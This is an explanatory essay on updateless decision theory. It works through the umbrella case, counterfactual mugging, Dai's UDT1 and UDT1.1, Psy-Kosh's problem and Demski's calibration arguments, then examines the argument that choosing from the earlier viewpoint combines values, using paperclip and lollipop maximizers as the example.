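# Updateless decision theory as a way of combining values across possibilities

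## What does it mean to choose before learning which possibility is real?

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it picks the plan that looked best before it learned how the world had turned out, then carries out its part of that plan whatever it has learned since. The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the idea in August 2009 on LessWrong, the website that hosted most of the discussion in the following years, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. Some of the writers who took it up think the earlier viewpoint also gives a basis for value aggregation, which means deriving one ranking of options from the values of several people, of one person's successive selves, or of rival moral hypotheses.

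Nearly all the terms needed to describe this kind of choice come from ordinary decision theory. Updateless decision theory differs from it only in special cases, so it makes sense to start with a case where the two agree.

### An umbrella and a forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The two possibilities, or branches, are that it rains and that it stays dry. The walker's prior, meaning the probabilities she starts with, is 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather. Her utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents what she wants: 10 for walking dry with her hands free, 5 for walking dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for getting wet.

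The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the three outcomes score 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. The ranking is the same, but now taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The choice changes because getting wet is now less bad relative to the other two outcomes. A utility function has to include this kind of information for its averages to be meaningful.

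Now go back to the original scores and add a forecast, which the walker hears before she leaves and which is right four times in five, in wet weather and dry. The forecast is an observation, and she responds to it by Bayesian updating: she discards whatever the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of what remains so that they again add up to 1. A rain forecast comes either before actual rain (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) or by mistake before dry weather (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08), so its total probability is 0.56. Having heard it, she should put the chance of rain at 0.48 / 0.56, or 6/7. The same sum for a dry forecast gives 3/11. Her situation then looks like this:

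```
Rain forecast (probability 0.56)
├─ take the umbrella:  5
└─ leave it at home:   0 if it rains (6/7), 10 if dry (1/7);  average 1.4

Dry forecast (probability 0.44)
├─ take the umbrella:  5
└─ leave it at home:   0 if it rains (3/11), 10 if dry (8/11);  average 7.3
```

She can choose before or after hearing the forecast. If she waits, she picks the act with the higher expected value, using the probabilities she holds at that moment. This is updateful choice, and it takes the *ex post* standpoint, meaning the one after the observation. If the forecast is rain, she takes the umbrella, because taking it has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 1.4. If the forecast is dry, she leaves it, because leaving it has an expected value of 7.3 and taking it has 5.

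She can also decide the night before, from the *ex ante* standpoint, by choosing a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four policies. Taking the umbrella only on a rain forecast is worth 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 7.3, which comes to 6. Always taking it is worth 5, never taking it is worth 4, and the opposite policy of taking it only on a dry forecast is worth 3. The best policy therefore consists of the same acts she would have picked on the day.

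This is no accident of the numbers. Write π(x) for the act that policy π prescribes after observation x. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) · (expected utility of π(x), given x)

Each observation contributes one term to the sum, and the walker's act after a rain forecast affects only the rain-forecast term. She therefore maximizes the sum by choosing the best act for each observation. It makes no difference whether she chooses the night before or in the morning.

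The argument assumes that the payoff in each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch. This condition is easy to overlook because everyday choices nearly always meet it. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, build it into their framework and illustrate it with a doctor who chooses a treatment after seeing a patient's symptoms. The outcome depends on the disease and the treatment, and what the doctor would have prescribed for other symptoms does not affect this patient. Under that condition, and with a single prior, the best plan before the observation and the best act after it cannot conflict.

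Economists call this kind of agreement dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff define it as the requirement that an agent's preferences after updating be consistent with the choices it made beforehand for each contingency. They describe it as the main justification for Bayesian updating. It also allows economists to treat a problem with many stages as a single choice made at the start.

The agreement can fail for reasons that have little to do with updateless decision theory. One is the lack of a single prior. Suppose a gambler knows only that each of two coin tosses is fair by itself; the second might always match the first, always differ from it, or be independent of it. A bookmaker offers her a bet on the second toss that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before either toss, the bet is worth $1 on average however the tosses are linked. After she sees the first toss, though, the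 chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. If she goes by the worst case, as the choosers Grünwald and Halpern study do, she will refuse the bet whether the first toss lands heads or tails, even though she wanted it before seeing the result.

Another reason to choose in advance is that the agent's preferences may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses Ulysses as its example. Before he sails, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then continue home, but he foresees that their song will change his preferences and that he would then choose to stay on the island. He has himself tied to the mast because he cannot rely on himself for the hour or so that the song affects him. Ulysses before the song and Ulysses during it are in effect two parties with different values, which is close to the kind of case the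 aggregation argument is about.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on LessWrong, presents the case that matters most for updateless decision theory. The agent has one prior, updates it correctly and wants the same thing throughout, yet the best choice judged before learning the result differs from the best choice judged afterwards. A being called Omega, which is perfectly honest and can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and tells you that the coin came up tails.

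There are two policies to compare, and dollars can stand in for utility.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Worth by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 under the prior, and refusing has an expected value of zero. If you update after seeing the coin land tails, the probability of heads falls to zero and the $10,000 drops out of the sum, so paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

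Unlike in the umbrella case, the condition fails here because your payoff on heads depends on Omega's prediction of what you would do on tails. In the formula for a policy's value, the act after tails now appears in the heads term as well, so you can no longer maximise the terms separately. An agent that considers only the tails term after seeing tails ignores the heads term, where its act does the most good.

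Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability r. On heads, someone disposed to pay then gets the $10,000 with probability r, and someone disposed to refuse gets it by mistake with probability 1 − r. Paying has the higher expected value under the prior whenever 5,000 × (2r − 1) is greater than 50, which means r must be above 0.505. At these stakes, the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. The coin does not have to be fair either. If the predictor is perfect, paying is better whenever the chance of heads is above about one in a hundred.

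Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. You learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so you can't sign a contract in advance to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refuse, which would have made paying the cheaper option even after tails. The deal happens only once, so you have no reputation to protect and no later round in which to win the money back. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel worlds, so you can't justify paying by supposing that another version of you is collecting the prize. The post ends by asking whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning, and people have disagreed about the answer ever since.

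In this case the ex ante standpoint is hypothetical, since you never had a chance to commit yourself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, allow for this by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point. (CDT is causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about.) They start from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right three times in four, a plan to take only the closed box is worth $750,000 on average, and a plan to take both is worth $251,000. Yet when you stand in front of the boxes, their contents are already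 fixed, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever they are.

Newcomb's problem and the mugging share a structure, but sticking to the better plan is harder in the mugging. People who do so in Newcomb's problem usually end up rich. In the mugging, a person who does so when Omega asks for money is certain to lose $100, and the whole gain lies in a branch that this person knows is not real. The arrangement looks rather like a transfer from a person who loses on tails to another who wins on heads, on terms that both would have accepted before the toss.

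### Combining values

Terms of that kind are much harder to find between two actual people. Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, start from the democratic idea that a collective decision should aggregate the preferences or opinions of the people it affects, and note that almost every important decision also involves uncertainty. The parties can also be one person's selves at different times, which Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats as a group whose values need aggregating. They can even be different sets of values, as in the essay *Geometric UDT*, which applies updateless choice to uncertainty about which values are the right ones to act on.

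In all these settings the obvious method is to add up everyone's utilities and choose the option with the highest total, but utilities have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. But the 0 and 1 are arbitrary. Scores of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff describe her equally well, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of her choices.

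But it can change the total. Suppose she must travel with a companion who likes Amsterdam best and Cardiff least, with Bangkok exactly halfway between.

| Destination | Traveller | Companion | Total | Companion × 4 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the first set of numbers they go to Bangkok, and with the second they go to Amsterdam. The companion has the same preferences in both calculations, and only the scale used to record them differs.

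Scoring everyone from 0 to 1 assumes that the distance between the worst and best options matters equally to everybody, and people's preferences over the options don't support that assumption. Two travellers may have the same ranking and the same attitude to every lottery, yet one may be thrilled by Cardiff while the other thinks of it as the least bad option. The encyclopedia's article on expected utility compares utilities to grades: a utility of 10 for Alice is no more equivalent to a utility of 10 for Bob than an A in differential equations is to an A in basket weaving.

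A common unit would not solve the problem, because people also want different things and often disagree about the facts. No destination suits both travellers best, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each one's preferences. By the time they discuss this, each already knows which weights would lead to the holiday they prefer, so each has a reason to argue for those weights.

The proposal based on updateless decision theory is to weigh the parties before their values diverge. At that point, each party is one possibility with a probability in a shared prior, and a single policy can cover them all.

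## How does updateless decision theory choose, and what is the case for it?

Dai designed the theory for one agent with one utility function, so we start with that case before adding parties who want different things. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the August 2009 post that introduced the theory, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm is a program, S, that takes an input X, which records all its memories and sensations, and returns its decision as an output Y.

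### The first version

Dai starts by asking what changes if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output. Most directly, every program that runs S on X as a subroutine receives Y. The choice also affects any program containing different code that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, with the agent inside it. If the universe also contains a predictor such as Omega, who works out what S would return, the prediction depends on the output of S just as the agent's movements do.

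An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has a list of candidates, each represented by a program, P₁, P₂ and so on. Each program has an execution history, a complete record of what happens when it runs. The utility function U scores a whole list of histories, E, with one history for each program. In the simplest case, what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. U then breaks down into a probability for each world and a utility for its history, and those probabilities are the prior.

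S usually can't work out everything that follows from its output. Dai therefore gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that somehow assigns probabilities to the possible histories, and leaves open how this would work. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the subroutine as M(X, Y, E), the probability of the histories E if S returns Y on input X. The value of an output is then

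EU(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and the agent returns the Y with the highest value. This version is now known as UDT1.

The agent uses the input X to identify which output it is choosing, but not to rule out worlds. If a world never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return on X, that world adds the same amount to the sum for every Y. The agent can therefore ignore that world without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the other probabilities.

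Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program. With heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's version, it looks like this:

```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin = tails and S("tails") = "pay":
        balance = balance − 100
    if coin = heads and Omega_predict(S, "tails") = "pay":
        balance = balance + 10,000
```

Suppose S has received the input "tails" and Omega predicts perfectly. If S returns "pay", the balance ends at $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the balance is $100 either way. The heads run still counts after the coin has landed tails, because its outcome depends on the value of S("tails").

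The same method gives ordinary Bayesian answers where they are appropriate. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and S has to state the probability that the next ball is red, given the balls drawn so far. A logarithmic scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The function with the best average score over every order in which the balls could come out returns the share of red among the remaining balls: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. These match the numbers a Bayesian gets by updating because S's prediction after two red balls, for example, affects the score only in runs that begin with two red balls. Planning and updating agreed in the umbrella case for the same reason.

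### Two copies who must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai described a problem that UDT1 can't be relied on to solve. Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

UDT1 evaluates only the outputs for the input it has received, so copy 1 needs some belief about how its choice is linked to copy 2's. If it believes that both copies will return the same letter, A and B are both worth nothing. If it believes that they will return different letters, A and B are both worth $10, and copy 1 may as well pick A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also pick A, in which case they get nothing.

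Dai's solution was to choose the outputs for all inputs together. The revised theory, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and evaluates every complete map f from inputs to outputs, which is what a policy is. In McAllister's notation, the value of a map is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the map f* with the highest value, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). The copies have four maps to consider.

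| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for best. Since the copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way, say in favor of the third row. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B.

A defender of UDT1 could give a UDT1 agent a mathematical intuition that assigns probability 1 to the $10 outcome when copy 1 returns A or copy 2 returns B, and probability 0 otherwise. The agent would then choose correctly. But UDT1 does not produce that intuition, and a programmer would have to solve the problem by hand before writing it into the program.

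The fault can occur without a tie. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, green is worth 10q to UDT1 and red is worth 5(1 − q). It will therefore press red whenever q is below 1/3, and it can end up with $5 instead of $10 because it thought it was unlikely to press green on the other occasion. UDT1.1 compares whole policies and presses green twice. This requires one enormous calculation covering every input the agent might ever receive, which Demski and colleagues consider infeasible for a powerful agent.

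The repair also assumes that everyone has the same code and the same preferences. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) reduces the theory to choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility, and presents it as a theory for a single player, who treats any other players as mechanisms to predict. Dai concluded that if reasoning about the links between choices can't always coordinate two copies with one goal, it probably can't produce a fair outcome among agents with different goals. Dai suggested that someone might have to directly specify a fair way to merge preferences and find a way to get the agents to join.

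### How it differs from other decision theories

The two standard decision theories in philosophy differ on what it means to consider an act you might not perform. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the expected utility you would have if you learned that you had done it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a case against each.

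Their case against the evidential theory concerns a trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher demands $100 million if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and the program won't pay, and explains all of this in the demand. On receiving the demand, an evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An updateless agent instead judges policies by the prior. Paying loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average, while refusing loses $0.6 million on average. The updateless agent therefore refuses, and it receives the demand only in the 0.4% of cases where there is a scandal.

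Soares and Fallenstein argue against the causal theory with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner treats the other program's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so both programs defect and get 1 each. Since identical programs return identical outputs, Dai's agent compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

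According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow either of the two standard theories would see the value of agreeing to the deal in counterfactual mugging if someone asked them beforehand, but would refuse to pay when the time came.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory is much closer to Dai's. Under it, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, including inside a predictor. Soares has described the main difference from Dai's view as one of method. Functional decision theory traces the effects of the output through something like a causal diagram, while Dai hopes to get them by conditioning on the output, as evidential decision theory conditions on acts. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* places Dai's theory in a wider family of "logical" decision theories.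 Some of these update on what the agent observes, and they are reliable only when the payoff depends on what the agent does given the observations it actually gets. An updateless theory also covers cases where the payoff depends on what the agent would have done after other observations.

### The wish to bind oneself

The best-known argument for the theory is that an agent who follows it has no reason to restrict its own future choices. AlephNeil uses a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why an agent might want to. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can read her intentions will take her to town only if she will pay on arrival. Being left in the desert is worth 0 to her, reaching town is worth 10, and paying costs 1.

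Once she is in town, refusing is worth 10 and paying is worth 9, so she will refuse if she chooses by what she knows at that point. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. While still in the desert, she would accept almost any contract that forced her to pay later, even one that lowered her payoff by 8. Likewise, an updateful agent that heard about Omega's game before the toss would give up to $4,950 for a way to make itself pay. An updateless agent doesn't need such a commitment, because it would pay without one.

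Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, even when it can take actions that rewrite its own later choices. The proof assumes that the world is "fair", which means that how well a policy does depends only on the agent's outward behavior. A world that punished programs for being written in C++ would be unfair. For every policy that includes rewriting, another policy produces the same behavior without it. In their example, a robot pretends to solder its circuits and then acts as the modified robot would have acted. Because the world is fair, the two policies have equal expected utility.

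UDT1 gets the same result only with the further assumption that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, each of its acts also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The assumption rules out cases like the red and green buttons.

Demski and colleagues find neither result satisfying. UDT1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so its proof doesn't involve an earlier self reasoning about whether to trust a later one. The UDT1 result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent coordinates well with itself. The theorems do show that self-binding would add nothing for an agent that keeps one prior and lives in a fair world.

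*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares, sets out the view that a decision theory is not at fault just because its followers would wish to bind themselves. It considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. On this view, taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000 and most who take one box leave with a million. The predictor rewards irrational people, so a rational person might well want to become irrational in advance.

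*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that keeps the recommendations but treats them as cooperation with one's past self. That removes the need for a special theory of choice, but it leaves open why people who never made a commitment should act as if they had. Philosophers discuss this problem as resolute and cohesive choice.

### A group that defeats itself

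Another argument comes from a problem posed by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, in which ten people want a charity to get as much money as possible. They go into separate rooms and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them at random becomes a "decider", and on tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether he or she is a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If every decider says yea, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If every decider says nay, it gets $700 either way. If the deciders disagree, it gets nothing.

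Before the toss, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550, less than the $700 from nay, so the group should plan to say nay. If you then learn that you are a decider, the chance of tails rises to 90%, because you were nine times as likely to be a decider on tails as on heads. Yea now seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, more than nay. But every decider can reason this way, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

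The LessWrong post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* challenged readers to find the error, and one reader replied that it comes from who makes the decision. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, nine of the ten people guess the result correctly from whether they are deciders, and one guesses wrongly. But on heads, the person who guesses wrongly makes the whole decision. A decider who is 90% sure of tails therefore can't give the group more than a 50% chance of the $1,000. The reader concluded that the $910 figure is false.

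The figure is correct when you are a decider, which happens half the time. In the other half, heads has a probability of 90%, and other people following the same reasoning decide for you.

| Everyone's policy | Average when you are a decider | Average when you are not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yea | $910 | $190 | $550 |
| Say nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Saying yea gains $210 in the cases where you decide and loses $510 in the cases where you don't. A decider who updates ignores the second group of cases, even though the reasoning that leads to yea also determines what happens in them. *SUDT*, which sets out a simplified updateless theory, argues that the problem is a type of counterfactual mugging.

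A decider can update and still get the right answer by dividing the credit for the donation. On tails, nine people produce it together, so each could claim a ninth of the credit. Yea is then worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110 to a decider, and nay is worth 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140. The problem therefore doesn't prove that nobody should update. It does show that members of a group can share a goal, hold correct probabilities and still do worse than if they had followed their own plan, when each of them chooses separately after learning something. Their problem is easier than the two travellers' problem, though, because the ten people have no conflict of values to resolve.

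### Putting a procedure into a problem

In the essay *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski (2026) argues against avoiding the dispute between updateless and updateful theories by saying that they answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best act. Philosophers often describe a decision problem as a set of beliefs and a set of available acts. Demski calls this a decision-point, and defines a decision procedure as a function that takes decision-points and returns acts. Demski uses "decision problem" for a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a result, which records what happens and how good it is. To compare two procedures, you put each into the same problem and see how well it does.

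This definition makes it possible to notice when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. In the Smoking Lesion, a standard test case, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. But if everyone like you follows that advice, with or without the lesion, your smoking is no evidence that you have it, and the statistics in the story don't apply to you. Demski thinks it unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then blame it for its choice. The beliefs should be calibrated, which means that they should match what happens when that procedure is in the problem. The essay has two ways of making this exact:

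- **Observation calibration.** Each time the problem calls on the procedure, it supplies an observation. The agent's probabilities must equal the true probabilities given that observation. The agent has no other memory to draw on.
- **Subjective-state calibration.** The problem supplies a complete state of belief. Those beliefs must match how things stand across all the occasions on which the state occurs, including occasions when Omega is only imagining the agent.

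The stricter treatment of imagined agents in the second condition helps updateful theories. If Omega predicts your answer by simulating you, then when Omega asks you for $100, you must consider that you may be the simulation. Paying might then be what earns the $10,000, and you can see this even with fully updated probabilities. The first condition lets Omega imagine you making an observation that never really occurs. Demski prefers this condition because it seems to cover more problems, and concludes that if we also judge procedures by their average results, updateless decision theory is optimal. Demski allows that the two conditions may be equally general, which would make this argument much weaker.

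Demski's main example contains a mistake. A small transparent box always holds some money. Omega also fills a large transparent box if you would leave the small one when you see the large one full. In the set-up, you see that the large box is full, but Demski then analyses the case where it is empty and says the updateless agent would still leave the small box. A commenter objected that if the large box is empty, you should obviously take the small one. Comparing the four possible policies confirms this.

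| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Omega fills it? | You get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Yes | The large sum |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | Yes | The large sum |
| Take both | Leave the small box | No | Nothing |
| Take both | Take the small box | No | The small sum |

Under the stated rule, what you would do on seeing an empty box has no effect on Omega, so the first two policies tie. If Omega sometimes leaves the box empty by mistake, the second is better. Demski's verdict fits a different rule, mentioned in a note to the essay, in which Omega considers what you would do on seeing the large box empty. The theories still lead to different outcomes once Demski's mistake is corrected. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory would take both boxes on seeing them full, so they find the large one empty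 and leave with the small sum, while the updateless agent gets the large sum.

Demski also acknowledges a drawback. Causal and evidential decision theory can work from the decision-point alone, although the causal theory also needs some causal information. An updateless agent needs a prior as well, which the decision problem doesn't provide. Updateless decision theory therefore yields a best procedure for each problem that meets the first condition, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. The drawback is small for an agent that already has a prior, as in many Bayesian models, and much larger for a person who has to decide what the prior should contain.

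The essay's last argument is that a shared purpose makes a set of decisions belong to one agent, and that good advice shouldn't set the parts of an agent against each other. One test would be whether the agent's choices are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other set of choices would serve one decision-point better without serving another worse. Demski thinks it can still be reasonable to refuse to pay Omega. Someone may care only about what happens in the real world, and may think that what is worth caring about depends partly on how the coin landed. For that person, heads and tails are more like two parties with different values than two chances for the same person to get rich. Demski describes this part of the argument as unfinished.

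## Why is the earlier viewpoint said to give a way to combine values?

Demski remarks that heads and tails can be like two parties with different values. This suggests extending the reasoning behind counterfactual mugging to parties who want different things. The argument for value aggregation makes this extension in six steps.

1. Before the parties' values diverge, there is one chooser with one prior over the branches.
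2. Each later self or party occupies one or more of the branches and has a utility function that scores what happens there.
3. The chooser scores a policy by averaging over the branches, using the prior. Each party's utility therefore gets a weight, equal to the probability of the branches it occupies.
4. The policy with the highest score is Pareto optimal. If another policy were better for one party and no worse for the others, it would have a higher score.
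5. Each party could have accepted this policy in advance, because it did not yet know which branch was real and expected to do at least as well as it would alone.
6. An updateless agent carries out the policy it would have chosen earlier, so the parties keep to the compromise after they learn whom it favors.

In symbols, the chooser picks the policy π with the highest

W(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ · Uᵢ(π)

where pᵢ is the probability of the branches that party i occupies, and Uᵢ(π) is the average score that party i's utility function gives the policy in those branches.

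Steps 3 and 5 are the weak ones. Step 3 adds up different parties' utilities as if they had a common unit. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because a Pareto optimal policy can still leave one party worse off than it would be alone.

### Lollipops and paperclips

Richard Ngo, who has written about AI and decision theory on LessWrong, gives an example with two agents. One wants to maximize paperclips and the other wants to maximize lollipops. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P the reverse is true. The agents turn out to be in world L. The lollipop maximizer tells the paperclip maximizer that, before it knew which world they were in, it committed to handing over all its resources in world P if the paperclip maximizer would do the same in world L. It now asks for the paperclip maximizer's resources.

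Ngo gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and each agent holds half the resources. Half the resources can produce 10 units of the easy good or 2 of the hard one, and all the resources can produce 20 or 4.

| Policy | World L | World P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent uses its own half | 2 paperclips, 10 lollipops | 10 paperclips, 2 lollipops | 6 paperclips, 6 lollipops |
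| Everything goes to the easy good | 20 lollipops | 20 paperclips | 10 paperclips, 10 lollipops |
| Everything goes to paperclips | 4 paperclips | 20 paperclips | 12 paperclips |
| Everything goes to lollipops | 20 lollipops | 4 lollipops | 12 lollipops |

Acting alone, each agent expects 6 of what it wants. If both put everything into the easy good in each world, each expects 10. In world L the paperclip maximizer loses the 2 paperclips it could have made and gets nothing in return. In world P it gets 20 paperclips instead of 10. This is the same kind of bet as Omega's, except that the other agent's commitment takes the place of Omega's prediction.

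Both agents are present in both worlds, so both weights in the formula are 1 and the chooser adds up the two averages. To do this, it has to choose a number k for how many paperclips a lollipop is worth. The four policies then score 6 + 6k, 10 + 10k, 12 and 12k, and the second is best whenever k is between 1/5 and 5. The gains from specializing are so large that the chooser can find the right policy with only a rough exchange rate.

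Outside that range, the compromise fails. If k is 1/10, making paperclips in both worlds scores 12 and the specialized policy scores 11. The lollipop maximizer then expects no lollipops, though it could have had 6 on its own. The paperclip policy is Pareto optimal, but the lollipop maximizer would never have agreed to it. One remedy is to consider only policies that give each agent at least its disagreement point, which is the 6 it gets without a deal. This rule comes from bargaining theory and doesn't follow from choosing early.

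The prior also affects who would agree to a deal. Suppose world P has a probability of 0.9. Without a deal, the lollipop maximizer expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 lollipops. Under the full swap it expects 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it should refuse. A different deal could still help both agents. If the lollipop maximizer keeps a quarter of the resources in world P, it makes one lollipop there and expects 2.9 overall. The paperclip maximizer then expects 13.5 paperclips, against 9.2 without a deal.

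### Who the earlier chooser is

Different writers apply this reasoning to different situations, and the steps don't hold equally well in all of them.

In the simplest situation, one agent has the same values throughout and only its circumstances vary. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the "parties" are you on heads and you on tails, and both want money. The first five steps hold, provided that a hypothetical moment before the toss counts as a moment of choice. Exchange rates pose no difficulty, because a single utility function scores both branches. People who argue over whether to pay are disagreeing about step 6. But the case involves no rival values, so a person can accept everything updateless decision theory recommends in it without learning anything about how to combine such values.

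In the second situation, an ancestor has successors who will value different things. Pettigrew's changing selves are one example, since a person of twenty has to make choices for a person of fifty who may care about other things. Another comes from the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. The philosopher of physics David Wallace describes one attitude an agent could take, which is to regard the people in the later branches as her descendants and act for their benefit. If she makes a bet that pays off in only one branch, their interests conflict, and she has to decide how much priority to give each of them. Wallace has defended a rival view, on which she should feel uncertain about the result even though all the results will occur.

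The ancestor really exists and has a prior, so steps 1 and 2 hold. Step 3 is harder to defend. Suppose she will turn into either a paperclip maximizer or a lollipop maximizer, with equal probability, and has to buy a machine before she finds out which. A paperclip machine makes 20 paperclips, a lollipop machine makes 20 lollipops, and a dual machine makes 12 of whichever she ends up wanting. If a lollipop counts the same as a paperclip, the dual machine is worth 12 and the others are worth 10 each. If a lollipop is worth two paperclips, the dual machine is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 24 = 18, and the lollipop machine is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20. Her prior gives the probability of each successor, but it doesn't determine which of these exchange rates she should use.

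Step 5 also changes meaning, because the successors weren't there to accept anything and the ancestor has to accept on their behalf. Step 6 works only if a successor regards a plan made by someone with different values as its own.

But the ancestor doesn't always need a compromise. If each successor cares about and affects only its own branch, the sum splits into separate terms, as it did for the walker with the umbrella. Under the best policy, each successor then does what it wants. A conflict arises when one choice affects several successors, as with the machine, or when successors with different values share a branch. It can also arise when one successor cares about what happens in another's branch.

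In the third situation, different people who were never one agent can only imagine a common starting point, as the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked their readers to do. For example, if you didn't know whether you would live now or much later, you wouldn't want the people alive now to take all the resources. But somebody alive now was never in that position.

For these people, step 1 is only a supposition, because no one ever held a prior over which of them to be. Any probabilities must come from elsewhere, such as a principle that everyone should count equally. Given those probabilities and an exchange rate, steps 3 and 4 are mathematically valid. Step 5 becomes a claim about what people would have accepted. Step 6 no longer follows from the theory as Dai designed it, because an updateless agent follows the plan that was best by its own prior, and these people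 have no such plan in common. They may have other good reasons to cooperate, especially if each can predict what the others will do.

### Whose utility function does the earlier chooser use?

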